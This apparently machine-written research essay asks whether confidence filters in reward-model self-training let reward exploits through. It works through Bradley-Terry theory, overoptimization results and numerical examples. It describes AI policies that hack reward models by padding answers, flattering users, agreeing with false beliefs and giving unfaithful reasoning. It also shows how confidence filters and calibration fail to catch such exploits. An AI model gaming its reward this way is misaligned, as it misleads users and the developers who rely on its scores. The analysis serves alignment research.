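# Why reward exploits can be the outputs a reward model labels most confidently

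## Reward models, pseudo-labels and the claim to be tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers train reward models because many good qualities are hard to write down as rules. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Developers then use the reward model's scores to train a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version of it for text.

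The training data consist of comparisons, in which an annotator sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that its information may be out of date, and the annotator prefers this second answer. Training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred response in each pair tends to get the higher score. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model for this, in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the *score gap*, the difference between their scores.

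Developers then train a language model, the *policy*, against these scores. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because without it the policy may drift far away and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

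The score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *gold reward*, which is the human judgement that developers care about. Human judgement is expensive to collect, so many experiments replace it with a cheaper standard, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer or a much larger reward model whose outputs are treated as correct.

### Exploits

An *exploit* is a response with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. Suppose a user asks how long a hard-boiled egg keeps in the fridge. One response is "About a week." Another runs to five tidy paragraphs with headings, explains which shelf to use and why the shell matters, and gives three weeks as the limit. If longer, tidier answers won most of the human comparisons in the training data, the reward model may score the wrong answer at 4.0 and the right one at 1.2. The example and its scores are invented, but the tendency is well known. The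 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that human raters struggle to evaluate complex answers and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The reward model learns this correlation, and the policy then pads its answers with repetition, formatting and empty phrases. The survey also describes policies that agree with a user's false belief or produce plausible reasoning unrelated to how they reached the answer.

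According to Wang and colleagues, a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training. Strong optimization later pushes the policy into regions of the output space that the reward model's training data covered only thinly, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

### Why developers want to update the reward model without new labels

That drift gives developers a reason to keep the reward model up to date. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the problem as distribution shift, because the reward model learned from the starting model's responses and the policy no longer writes such responses. They also show that even unlimited comparisons of the old responses would not fix this. No reward model reproduces human judgement exactly, so the model that best fits the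 old responses generally differs from the one that best fits the new ones.

The straightforward remedy is to repeatedly sample responses from the current policy and ask people to compare them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* already included a variant that kept collecting samples and periodically retrained the reward model. But Ackermann and colleagues call fresh comparisons costly and time-consuming, and Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, note that the process adds complexity and that keeping label quality high over a long period takes work. Labeling can also be too slow. *CoRe* (2026), which deals with video generators, reports that the policy needs only a few hundred updates to escape a fixed reward model, too few for a new round of preference labels to keep up.

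Developers have therefore looked for updates that need no new human labels. Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old comparisons so that those resembling the current policy's output count for more. *Cooper* (2025) describes a system that updates the reward model during reinforcement learning with labels that need no manual annotation, and leaves updating without external language models to future work. The reward model itself is the source of labels that takes the least extra work, and it is the one considered here.

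### The self-training loop

A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model produces and developers use for training in place of a human label. *Self-training* means retraining a model on its own pseudo-labels, usually over several rounds. For a reward model and its policy, the loop works as follows.

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample a pair of responses to each from the current policy.
2. Score both responses with the reward model, and record the higher-scoring one as the winner.
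3. Compute the model's confidence in that label, and keep the pair only if the confidence exceeds a threshold.
4. Retrain the reward model on the kept pairs together with the original human comparisons.
5. Train the policy against the new reward model, and go back to the first step.

Step 3 is the *confidence filter*. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) set the threshold at 0.8, though they drew their unlabelled pairs from existing datasets and not from a policy under training. They explain that the loop needs a filter because a model retrained on all of its own labels performs just as it did before. What the reward model learns from the loop therefore depends on which labels pass the filter. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a similar filter, which converts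 the score gap into a probability and drops every pair whose probability is too close to one half.

The egg question shows what can go wrong. The two answers' scores differ by 2.8, which gives a confidence of about 94 per cent under the Bradley-Terry formula. The pair passes a threshold of 80 per cent, so the reward model trains on it exactly as if an annotator had chosen the answer that gives three weeks.

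### The claim in testable form

One such pair proves nothing about filters in general, since a filter could let a few exploits through and still remove most of them. The claim is comparative. Take many pairs of samples from a policy that has trained against the reward model. Let c be the confidence of each pseudo-label, τ the threshold, and E the event that the label wrongly favours an exploit, meaning that the reward model's winner is an exploit and the gold reward puts the other response ahead. The claim is then

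P(E | c > τ) > P(E | c ≤ τ).

The claim is that wrong labels in favour of exploits make up a larger share of the pairs above the threshold than of the pairs below it. A filter that kept pairs at random would make the two shares equal on average, so the claim means that the confidence filter selects these wrong labels more often than chance would. There is reason to suspect this because policy training pushes up the reward model's score, and the gap between scores also sets the confidence.

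The claim can hold even if confident labels are more accurate overall. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs pass the filter. Among those 400, 40 labels wrongly favour an exploit and 20 are wrong for some other reason, so 85 per cent are right. Among the 600 that fail, 24 wrongly favour an exploit and 186 are wrong for other reasons, mostly because the two responses were hard to tell apart, so 65 per cent are right. Filtering raises accuracy from 73 per cent in the whole pool to 85 per cent in the kept part. But it also raises the share of labels that wrongly favour an exploit from 6.4 to 10 per cent, and these now make up two thirds of the errors, up from under a quarter. This may well be the worse mixture for retraining, since mistakes that all reward padding do not cancel out as scattered mistakes tend to. These figures are also invented, but they show why a finding that accuracy rises with confidence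 would not settle whether the claim is true.

The closest quantity to this one in the literature is the *hacked share*, which Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) define in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* as the proportion of accepted responses that are wrong. They study policies trained against an automatic pass/fail check, such as a set of software tests, and derive the condition under which the hacked share grows. The condition depends on two terms. The first is never negative and increases as wrong responses make up more of the accepted total. The second can be positive or negative, depending on whether the changes that move the policy from rejected to correct responses also move it from correct responses to wrong but accepted ones. An increase in the hacked share can therefore lead to further increases while the pass rate rises, although Moya and colleagues note that the condition is local and that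 growth can stop as the policy changes. A pass/fail check has no confidence threshold, so the result supports the claim only by analogy.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the complete record of such training, including every prompt, response and verdict, cannot show whether any accepted response is wrong, because the record would look the same if all of them were right. Much the same problem arises when a reward model labels its own data. Testing the claim by counting the exploits on either side of the threshold therefore requires outside labels, from people or from an exact check. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly advises engineers to track examples with unusually high reward and weak independent validation.

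### Three quantities that go by the name of confidence

Confidence here means the probability that the reward model assigns to its own label, which in a Bradley-Terry model depends only on the score gap. For reward models that give a verdict in words, the counterpart is the margin between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. The model already computes these probabilities when it labels a pair. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) plotted the margin against correctness on a fixed dataset of preference pairs and found that accuracy rose steeply with it. This result makes a confidence filter look sensible, but the responses in the dataset did not come from a policy trained against the judging model.

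Developers also measure agreement within an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same response. They treat the average score as reliable if the scores are close together and as doubtful if they are spread out. Agreement can be low even when one model gives a label high probability, since that model may show a very large score gap between two responses where the others show none. *LEASE* (2024), which studies the behaviour of simulated agents and not text, uses both measures and keeps a pseudo-label only if its probability is high and its uncertainty is low. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between members. A *shared error*, one that every member makes on the same response, remains in the average and causes no disagreement.

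Agreement between repeated samples gives a different kind of confidence, which need not involve the reward model's scores. Lang and colleagues draw ten responses to each instruction from the policy, group those that mean the same thing, and take the share of the largest group as the confidence. The preferred response in the pseudo-label comes from that group. *ConsistRM* (2026) builds its pseudo-labels from the agreement of a judging model's verdicts with one another and with those of earlier training rounds. Such numbers measure consistency, so a policy that has learned to answer "three weeks" nine times out of ten would get a confidence of 90 per cent for that answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes the general point that rewards based on a majority vote reinforce agreement whether or not the agreed answer is correct.

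### The objection from novelty

An obvious objection to the claim is that a confidence filter should remove exploits. On this view, exploits arise because optimization pushes the policy into regions where the reward model had little training data, and confidence should be low there if it is estimated well. If a filter keeps exploits, the fault lies with its uncertainty estimate, not with filtering.

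Some evidence supports the objection. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to discard information irrelevant to preference and looked at where responses fell in its internal representation. Responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploits lay far from those of the starting model, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close. The pattern held across four language models and fifteen datasets, and was regular enough for them to build a statistical test that flags the outliers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a policy that quickly finds responses that score high with some members of an ensemble but not others. Disagreement on those responses would be high, which would give a filter based on it a usable signal.

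Whether this objection defeats the claim depends on what the filter measures. The distance that Miao and colleagues compute is a separate statistic and is not part of the Bradley-Terry probability. A response can also be unusual as a whole but familiar in the feature that drives its score. No annotator has seen this five-paragraph answer about eggs, but the training data contain many long answers that won. Ensembles come closer to measuring novelty, though only where their members make different errors. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022), in a study of language reward models, found estimated uncertainty only weakly related to error. The objection therefore holds for an ideal uncertainty estimate, but how close the filters in use come to that ideal is an open question.

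### What kinds of evidence bear on the claim

No published study appears to have tested the claim directly. A direct test would take pairs from an optimized policy, filter them by the reward model's confidence, and use outside labels to count the exploits among both the kept and the discarded pairs. Most of the evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the claim.

Mathematical arguments can show that the claim follows from stated assumptions about how scores and errors are distributed, and can identify the limits of what a well-behaved confidence or an ensemble guarantees, but they can't show that real reward models meet those assumptions. Measurements of fixed reward models can show how closely confidence matches accuracy, but mostly on pairs that no one optimized against the model, so the two could match there and still differ on policy samples. Experiments with a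 known gold reward follow the policy as it trains, so they can show when a gap between proxy and gold reward opens and how large it becomes. The claim requires such a gap, but a rising average score does not reveal the model's confidence on individual pairs.

Self-training experiments come closest to testing the loop itself. A reward model that gets worse over the rounds is consistent with the claim, but ordinary labelling noise could also cause the decline. If the model improves on a benchmark, exploits may still have passed the filter, especially when the unlabelled pairs came from a fixed dataset, as they did for He and colleagues. Trials of remedies, such as restarting the model from earlier weights or adding a few outside labels, can show whether a change in the loop stops the damage. They help identify the cause only if the remedy affects the filter's errors and nothing else in the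 training.

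## Theory: how the score gap becomes the confidence

### One number with two uses

Developers train the policy to raise a number, and the confidence filter computes its confidence from the same number. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, write out the usual design. The reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs the score r. The Bradley-Terry formula converts two scores into a probability:

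P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

With g as the size of the score gap, the confidence c in a pseudo-label is

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), or equally g = ln(c / (1 − c)).

Equal scores give a confidence of 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.8 requires a score gap of at least 1.39, a threshold of 0.95 requires 2.94, and a threshold of 0.99 requires 4.60. A confidence filter on a Bradley-Terry model therefore selects pairs only by their score gap, and the gold reward does not enter the formula.

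Each extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds of winning by about 2.7. In the egg example, a gap of 2.8 gave the padded answer a confidence of about 94 per cent. If the policy then learns to add a sixth paragraph that scores another point, the gap becomes 3.8 and the confidence rises to about 98 per cent, though the answer still gives three weeks as the limit.

However, if training raised every response's score by the same amount, the score gaps and confidences would not change. Gaps widen when the policy starts using a feature that raises the score but appears in only some of its responses. A policy that is still learning an exploit produces such a mixture, for example some padded answers and some plain ones to the same prompt.

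### Why training keeps widening the gaps

Training the reward model also widens gaps. For one human comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss is ln(1 + exp(−g)), where g is now the preferred response's score minus the other's. Training increases g, and the size of the loss gradient with respect to g is one minus the probability that the model already gives to the annotator's choice. That size is 0.05 at a gap of 2.94 and 0.001 at a gap of 6.9. It never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes the loss.

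*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. The paper assumes that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent then drives the margin of every example to infinity, and the weights grow roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps.

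The result also applies to the last layer of a reward model. The score is a weighted sum of the features in the network's final representation, so the score gap between two responses is the same weighted sum of the differences in their features. The Bradley-Terry loss on a pair is therefore the logistic regression loss on those differences, with the score gap as the margin. The data are separable if the last layer can rank every training pair as the annotators did.

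The theorem doesn't fully cover training in which the rest of the network changes too, but Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image classifier. Between its 50th and its 4,000th pass through the data, the size of the last layer's weights doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the classifier became more confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues point out that the classifier was not getting worse, which is true if only the predicted class matters. But mistakes that keep growing more confident will eventually pass a confidence filter with any fixed threshold.

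Two things limit this growth in practice. Human annotators disagree, and when the same pair has conflicting labels, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. If three in four annotators prefer response A, that gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Doubling the gap also requires roughly squaring the number of training steps, for example from a thousand to a million, and most developers stop long before that.

Pseudo-labels remove the first of these brakes. The reward model's labels always agree with its own scores, so the weights that produced the labels already separate the pseudo-labelled data. Retraining the last layer on these data alone widens every score gap, including the gap between an exploit and the better answer it beat. This fits the observation by He and colleagues that a model retrained on all of its own labels performs just as it did before, since the order of the scores can stay the same while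 the gaps grow. Human comparisons in the training mix counteract the widening only where they bear on the same features. Developers could avoid the effect by training towards the model's stated probability, say 0.94, instead of an outright win, because a label that matches the model's output would produce no gradient. But the loop considered here records a winner.

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training drives preference probabilities towards 1, so Hong and colleagues add a penalty to the loss that pulls each probability back towards an uninformative prior. The best probability for a training pair is then below 1. With their uniform prior, it is two thirds at a penalty weight of 1 and 92 per cent at a weight of 0.1, so the score gap stops growing at 0.69 or 2.40 respectively. Hong and colleagues conclude that this prevents over-optimization in theory, but their proof supports a narrower claim. It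 assumes that training can freely set the model's outputs on each training pair, and it does not limit the score of a response that the policy writes afterwards.

### Confidence far from the training data

Neural networks can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data, which counters the objection that confidence ought to be low on novel responses. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for ReLU networks, a large class whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and its outputs change linearly with the input inside each one. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the output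 for each class changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes happen to have the same rate, the gap between the highest output and the others grows in proportion to the distance, so the confidence tends to 100 per cent.

Hein and colleagues add that dividing all the outputs by a constant, a common way to recalibrate a classifier, does not make these inputs detectable. Letting the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low does not help either, because its confidence on these inputs is high.

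Their experiments separate two things that the novelty objection runs together. They trained four image classifiers in the ordinary way and measured the average confidence on three sorts of image:

| Training data | Held-out images of the same kind | Random noise | Noise adjusted to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.98 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
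| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Confidence fell on random noise, as the objection predicts, though not far on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It no longer fell once a search had adjusted the noise to raise it, even though the adjusted images looked nothing like digits or objects. Policy optimization is more like the search than like the random noise, because it looks for outputs that the reward model scores highly, but it is a much weaker search. Hein and colleagues could change every pixel and follow the network's gradients, whereas a policy has to write text and is usually penalized for moving away from its starting point.

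The theorem does not apply directly to reward models. It assumes a piecewise linear network whose inputs can grow without limit, and Hein and colleagues note that even images fail the second condition, since pixel values have a fixed range. A language model with a limited context has only a finite number of possible inputs, and some of its components are not piecewise linear. The theorem and the image experiments are therefore reasons to doubt that confidence falls on unfamiliar responses, but they do not establish how a reward model for text behaves.

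Training can also reduce the problem. When Hein and colleagues trained their classifiers to be unsure about noise, including noise adjusted to raise confidence, average confidence on the adjusted noise fell to between 0.01 and 0.16, while the error rate on real images changed by less than half a percentage point. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a classifier with one extra class cannot become arbitrarily confident in its original classes far from the data, because the extra class dominates there. A Bradley-Terry reward model has only two outcomes, whose probabilities add up to one, so to use this method developers would have to add a third outcome, such as "cannot judge", and change the formula for confidence.

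### Selection for high scores also selects errors

Even a reward model with modest, well-behaved errors will overrate the responses that a search picks out. Write the proxy reward as the gold reward plus an error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, gives the exact result for the case where the two parts are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If both have an average of zero, a response with proxy reward s has

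expected gold reward = s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)),

expected error = s × Var(error) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Take a gold variance of 3 and an error variance of 1. A response that scores 1 then has an expected error of 0.25, and a response that scores 4 has an expected error of 1.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper studies best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With the variances above, the best of 4 responses scores 2.06 on average, of which 0.51 is error, and the best of 16 scores 3.53, of which 0.88 is error.

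If errors are independent and normal, a wide score gap exaggerates the difference in quality but still reliably shows which response is better. By the same formula, a score gap of 2.94 corresponds to an expected gap of 2.2 in gold reward, and the higher-scoring response is the better one in 96 per cent of such pairs. At a score gap of 1.39, the figure is 80 per cent. Under this assumption, more confident labels are more likely to be correct, and a confidence filter works as intended.

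Gao and colleagues draw a related conclusion about average rewards. If independent noise were the only source of error in the proxy reward, the gold reward would keep rising whenever the proxy reward rose. In their experiments the gold reward eventually fell, so there must have been another source of error. They attribute most of the fall to responses outside the range of the reward model's training data, such as answers that keep getting longer after extra length stops helping.

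A limited supply of comparisons has an effect of its own. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model each possible response as having an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. They prove that no policy trained from M comparisons can improve the average gold reward by more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

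where K measures how far the policy may move from its starting point and p is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. The limit is the same whether the annotators are perfectly reliable or make Bradley-Terry errors. Setting p to 1, the most generous case, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 4.7σ and 300,000 allow 5.2σ. Tenfold more data buys very little. Once K passes the logarithmic term, a policy that keeps moving can still raise its proxy reward, but its gold reward has nowhere further to go, and the additional proxy reward is error.

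This model leaves out how real reward models generalize. It treats each response's reward as independent of the others, so comparisons give no information about responses they don't include, and choosing such a response gives an average result rather than a bad one. The formula sets an upper limit on improvement but does not by itself imply exploits. Khalaf and colleagues' result for best-of-n also leaves open whether exploits occur. They prove that as n increases, the gold reward rises steadily, falls steadily, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Which of these happens depends on how the gold reward behaves among responses with the highest proxy scores, and so on what kind of errors the proxy makes there.

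### Heavy tails and errors that depend on quality

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show how much the effect of reward errors depends on their tails, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, while in a light-tailed one it shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve.

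Kwa and colleagues keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and study how their expected gold reward changes as the threshold rises. They assume that errors are independent of gold reward. If the errors have very light tails, as normally distributed errors do, and gold reward has no upper limit, the expected gold reward of the kept responses grows without limit. If the errors have heavy tails and the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected gold reward falls back to the average for all responses. An extremely high score is then almost always the result of one enormous error, because such an error is more likely than any combination of high gold reward and moderate error.

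The heavy-tailed result applies to pseudo-labels because a score gap is the sum of a gold gap and an error gap. If the error gap is heavy-tailed, the expected gold gap shrinks to zero as the score gap becomes very wide. The most confident labels are then right only about half the time, even though the model assigns them a probability of nearly 100 per cent.

The reward models tested so far do not seem to be in this situation. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models and found that their scores mostly looked normally distributed. For the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, the distribution was ambiguous on random strings of tokens but looked light-tailed on text written by a chat model. They also searched for the inputs this model scores highest. The best one they found was so improbable as text that a policy producing it 1% of the time would move far from its starting point to gain 0.02 or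 0.03 points in average reward. These tests measured whole scores, and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also concede that a stronger search might find more extreme inputs.

The filter can still fail when errors are light-tailed, because the reassuring result also requires errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think this assumption fails in practice, and suggest that this explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all other responses receive no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the expected gold reward of responses scoring above a threshold tends to zero as the threshold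 rises.

About 68 per cent of all responses are middling, with a gold reward between −1 and 1. They make up about 58 per cent of responses that score above 1, so a mild filter helps a little, but about 97 per cent of those that score above 3. A score that high is far more likely to come from a large error than from real quality, and the reward model makes errors only on middling responses. A developer who checked the reward model at moderate scores would find that higher scores meant better responses, and would have no warning that this stops being true further up the scale.

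Exploits show a more damaging form of the same dependence. In the counterexample the errors occur on middling responses, whereas the padding, flattery or invented detail that raises an exploit's score often also lowers its gold reward.

### A worked example with one reward model

A simple model shows how this affects a confidence filter. Suppose the scores of a policy's ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of exploits follow the same distribution plus a bonus of 4. The gold reward rates all exploits equally, and below every ordinary response. The loop samples pairs of independent responses. When a pair contains one exploit and one ordinary response, the exploit scores higher more than 99 per cent of the time, and the label is then wrong.

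If a policy exploits the reward model in 1 per cent of its responses, 1,980 of every 100,000 pairs (2.0 per cent) contain one exploit and one ordinary response. The score gap in these mixed pairs averages 4, with a standard deviation of 1.41. In the other 98,020 pairs it averages 0, with the same standard deviation.

A filter at 0.95 confidence keeps pairs whose score gap exceeds 2.94. For a pair of ordinary responses, that gap is more than two standard deviations, so only 3.7 per cent of the unmixed pairs pass, or about 3,660. For a mixed pair, it is below the average gap, and 77 per cent pass, or about 1,530. Mixed pairs therefore make up 29 per cent of the labels that the filter keeps, and these labels wrongly favour an exploit. Such labels make up only 0.5 per cent of the pairs that the filter discards, so the inequality in the claim holds by a wide margin.

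The outcome depends on how common the exploit is:

| Exploits among the policy's responses | Mixed pairs among all pairs | Mixed pairs among those above 0.8 | Mixed pairs among those above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 24% | 68% |
| 20% | 32% | 58% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | 32% | 58% | 91% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 29% |

Raising the confidence threshold, the usual response to noisy pseudo-labels, makes the problem worse in every case here. Moving it from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the share of unmixed pairs that pass from 33 to 3.7 per cent, but the share of mixed pairs only from 97 to 77 per cent. At a threshold of 0.99, mixed pairs make up 85 per cent of the kept labels even when just one response in a hundred is an exploit.

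These numbers depend on a large bonus. With a bonus of 1 instead of 4, and 1 per cent exploits, wrong labels in favour of an exploit make up 1.5 per cent of all labels and 4.4 per cent of those above 0.95. With no bonus the two shares would be equal. The spread of ordinary scores matters as much. If the standard deviation is 3 and the bonus stays at 4, the share rises only from 1.6 per cent of all labels to 2.4 per cent of those above 0.95, because many pairs of ordinary responses also have wide score gaps. Scores could be this spread out on prompts with clearly right and wrong answers that the reward model can tell apart. The effect is therefore weak unless an exploit adds much more to the score than ordinary differences in quality do.

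The same arithmetic shows how the filter changes as score gaps grow. Suppose further training doubles every score, so that the standard deviation is 2 and the bonus 8. Almost a third of all pairs now pass the 0.95 threshold, up from 5 per cent, and the filter behaves as a 0.81 filter did before. Mixed pairs fall from 29 to 6 per cent of the kept labels, although 96 per cent of them now pass instead of 77. Uniform growth of the gaps therefore loosens the filter without concentrating exploits among the kept labels. Exploits become more concentrated when the bonus for the exploited feature grows faster than the other differences between scores. Retraining on labels that mostly reward that feature would probably cause this.

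### What happens when the exploit spreads

The share of mixed pairs falls again in the last rows of the table, because a policy that exploits the reward model in 99 per cent of its responses rarely produces an ordinary one. In most pairs, both responses carry the bonus, so it cancels out of the score gap.

Nearly all of the policy's output is now bad, so the fall is not a sign of recovery. Most of the labels that pass the filter compare one exploit with another, and they reflect whatever other differences affect the reward model's scores. These labels do little to strengthen the preference for the exploit and nothing to correct it. Mislabelled pairs therefore do the most damage in the middle of the process, while the exploit is spreading. At that stage, a policy may still look healthy to its developers even if a fifth of its responses exploit the reward model.

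This limit also depends on drawing both responses from the current policy. Some developers might instead pair each new response with a stored one from the starting model to measure progress. If every new response is an exploit and every stored one is ordinary, then every pair is mixed, 77 per cent of pairs pass the 0.95 threshold, and nearly all the labels that pass are wrong. Saturation also ends if the policy finds a new exploit. Once all its answers are padded, a few that also flatter the user may score higher still, and pairing those with the other padded answers creates the same problem as pairing the first padded answers with plain ones.

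### Models whose confidence is not a score gap

This reasoning assumes a reward model that scores each response separately and compares the scores by the Bradley-Terry formula. Reward models that give a verdict read both responses together and assign no separate scores, so there is no score gap, and the probability of a verdict can depend on how the two responses look side by side. A policy trained to win these comparisons still pushes up the model's stated probability, because it is optimizing that probability. But bonuses need not add or cancel as they do with separate scores, so two padded answers might get a confident verdict or an uncertain one.

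Confidence from repeated votes departs further from the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a judging model prefers response A with 55 per cent probability. In a Bradley-Terry model this corresponds to a score gap of 0.2, and any reasonable threshold would reject the pair. If the developers have the judge always return its most probable verdict, ten votes will all go to A, and the share of agreeing votes will be 100 per cent. If they sample verdicts from the judge's probabilities, the share will be around 55 per cent. The confidence therefore depends on the sampling method as well as on how strongly the judge prefers one response, and a policy could in principle raise it without widening any score gap.

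The reward model of Hong and colleagues, an intermediate case, keeps the Bradley-Terry formula for the preference probability but gives each response a second score, which represents the amount of evidence behind the preference. A filter could reject wide gaps with little evidence. The gap alone would then no longer determine confidence, provided that the evidence score stays low on exploits. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the same network produces both scores from the same representation of the response.

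## Theory: what calibration and ensemble agreement can guarantee

Developers usually trust a confident pseudo-label because the reward model's confidence matched its accuracy in earlier tests or because several reward models agree on the label. Both are good reasons under certain conditions, but policy training can break those conditions.

### Calibration on one set of data

A model is *calibrated* on a set of data if its confidence equals its accuracy there. Among the pairs that it labels with a confidence of 0.9 it gets 90 per cent right, and likewise at every other level:

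P(label is right | confidence = c) = c.

Calibration is defined over a particular collection of pairs, so a model can be calibrated on one collection and badly calibrated on another. Developers normally check it on held-out human comparisons. The result carries over to the policy's outputs only if score gaps of the same size correspond to the same share of correct labels in both sets. Policy training changes this share because it changes what produces the gaps. A gap of 3 that came from a real difference in quality before training may come mostly from padding afterward.

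The worked example from the last section, in which exploits receive a bonus of 4 points, shows how far accuracy can fall below confidence. Suppose the reward model is perfectly calibrated on pairs of ordinary responses, and only one response in 10,000 in the human comparisons is an exploit. Exploits then make about 0.4 per cent of the labels above a threshold of 0.95 wrong. This lowers the accuracy of those labels by less than half a percentage point from about 97 per cent, which few developers would notice. If the policy later exploits the same reward model in 1 per cent of its responses, 29 per cent of the labels above the threshold wrongly favour an exploit. Accuracy falls to about 68 per cent, while average confidence stays at about 97 per cent.

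### Temperature scaling

When a model turns out to be overconfident, the usual repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides all its scores by a constant T. The confidence becomes

c = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T)).

Developers choose the temperature T that best fits a set of labelled pairs, and an overconfident model gets a T above 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling that leaves all of a classifier's predictions unchanged, so it never corrects a wrong label. With two options, it also preserves the order of the pairs by confidence, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes, because confidence rises with g at every temperature.

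A rule that keeps the 5,000 most confident pairs will therefore keep the same 5,000 at any temperature, but the number that pass a fixed threshold changes with T. In the worked example, a pair at T = 2 needs an original score gap of 5.89 to reach a confidence of 0.95. Out of 100,000 pairs, with exploits making up 1 per cent of responses, about 180 pairs that match an exploit with an ordinary response still pass, along with about 3 others. The share of kept labels that wrongly favour an exploit rises from 29 to 98 per cent. A developer who fitted T on the policy's own outputs, using outside labels, would see the overconfidence and raise T. The same threshold would then keep fewer labels, and a higher share of them would wrongly favour exploits.

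Temperature scaling can change the order of confidences when there are more than two options, for instance when a judging model may also declare a tie. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example in which two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512. At T = 3 these become 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. Such reversals require a rare combination of scores, so developers can't rely on temperature scaling to move exploits down the list. A recalibration that gave a score gap of 5 less confidence than a gap of 2 would move them down, but it would also throw out the best ordinary labels, and to fit it developers would need outside labels for the policy's outputs.

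### The optimizer's curse

A stricter condition concerns the scores themselves. Suppose that, on the policy's current outputs,

E[gold reward | proxy reward = s] = s

for every score s. A response that scores 4 is then worth 4 on average. If the loop samples two responses independently, the expected difference in their gold rewards equals their score gap, so confident labels favour the better response on average.

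The condition allows some exploits, but it restricts them most at high scores. Suppose no response is worth more than 5 and exploits are worth 0 or less. Among responses scored 4, at most one in five can be an exploit, because otherwise their average worth would fall below 4. At a score of 1, the limit is four in five. This works against the claim, which requires exploits to be more common among confident labels.

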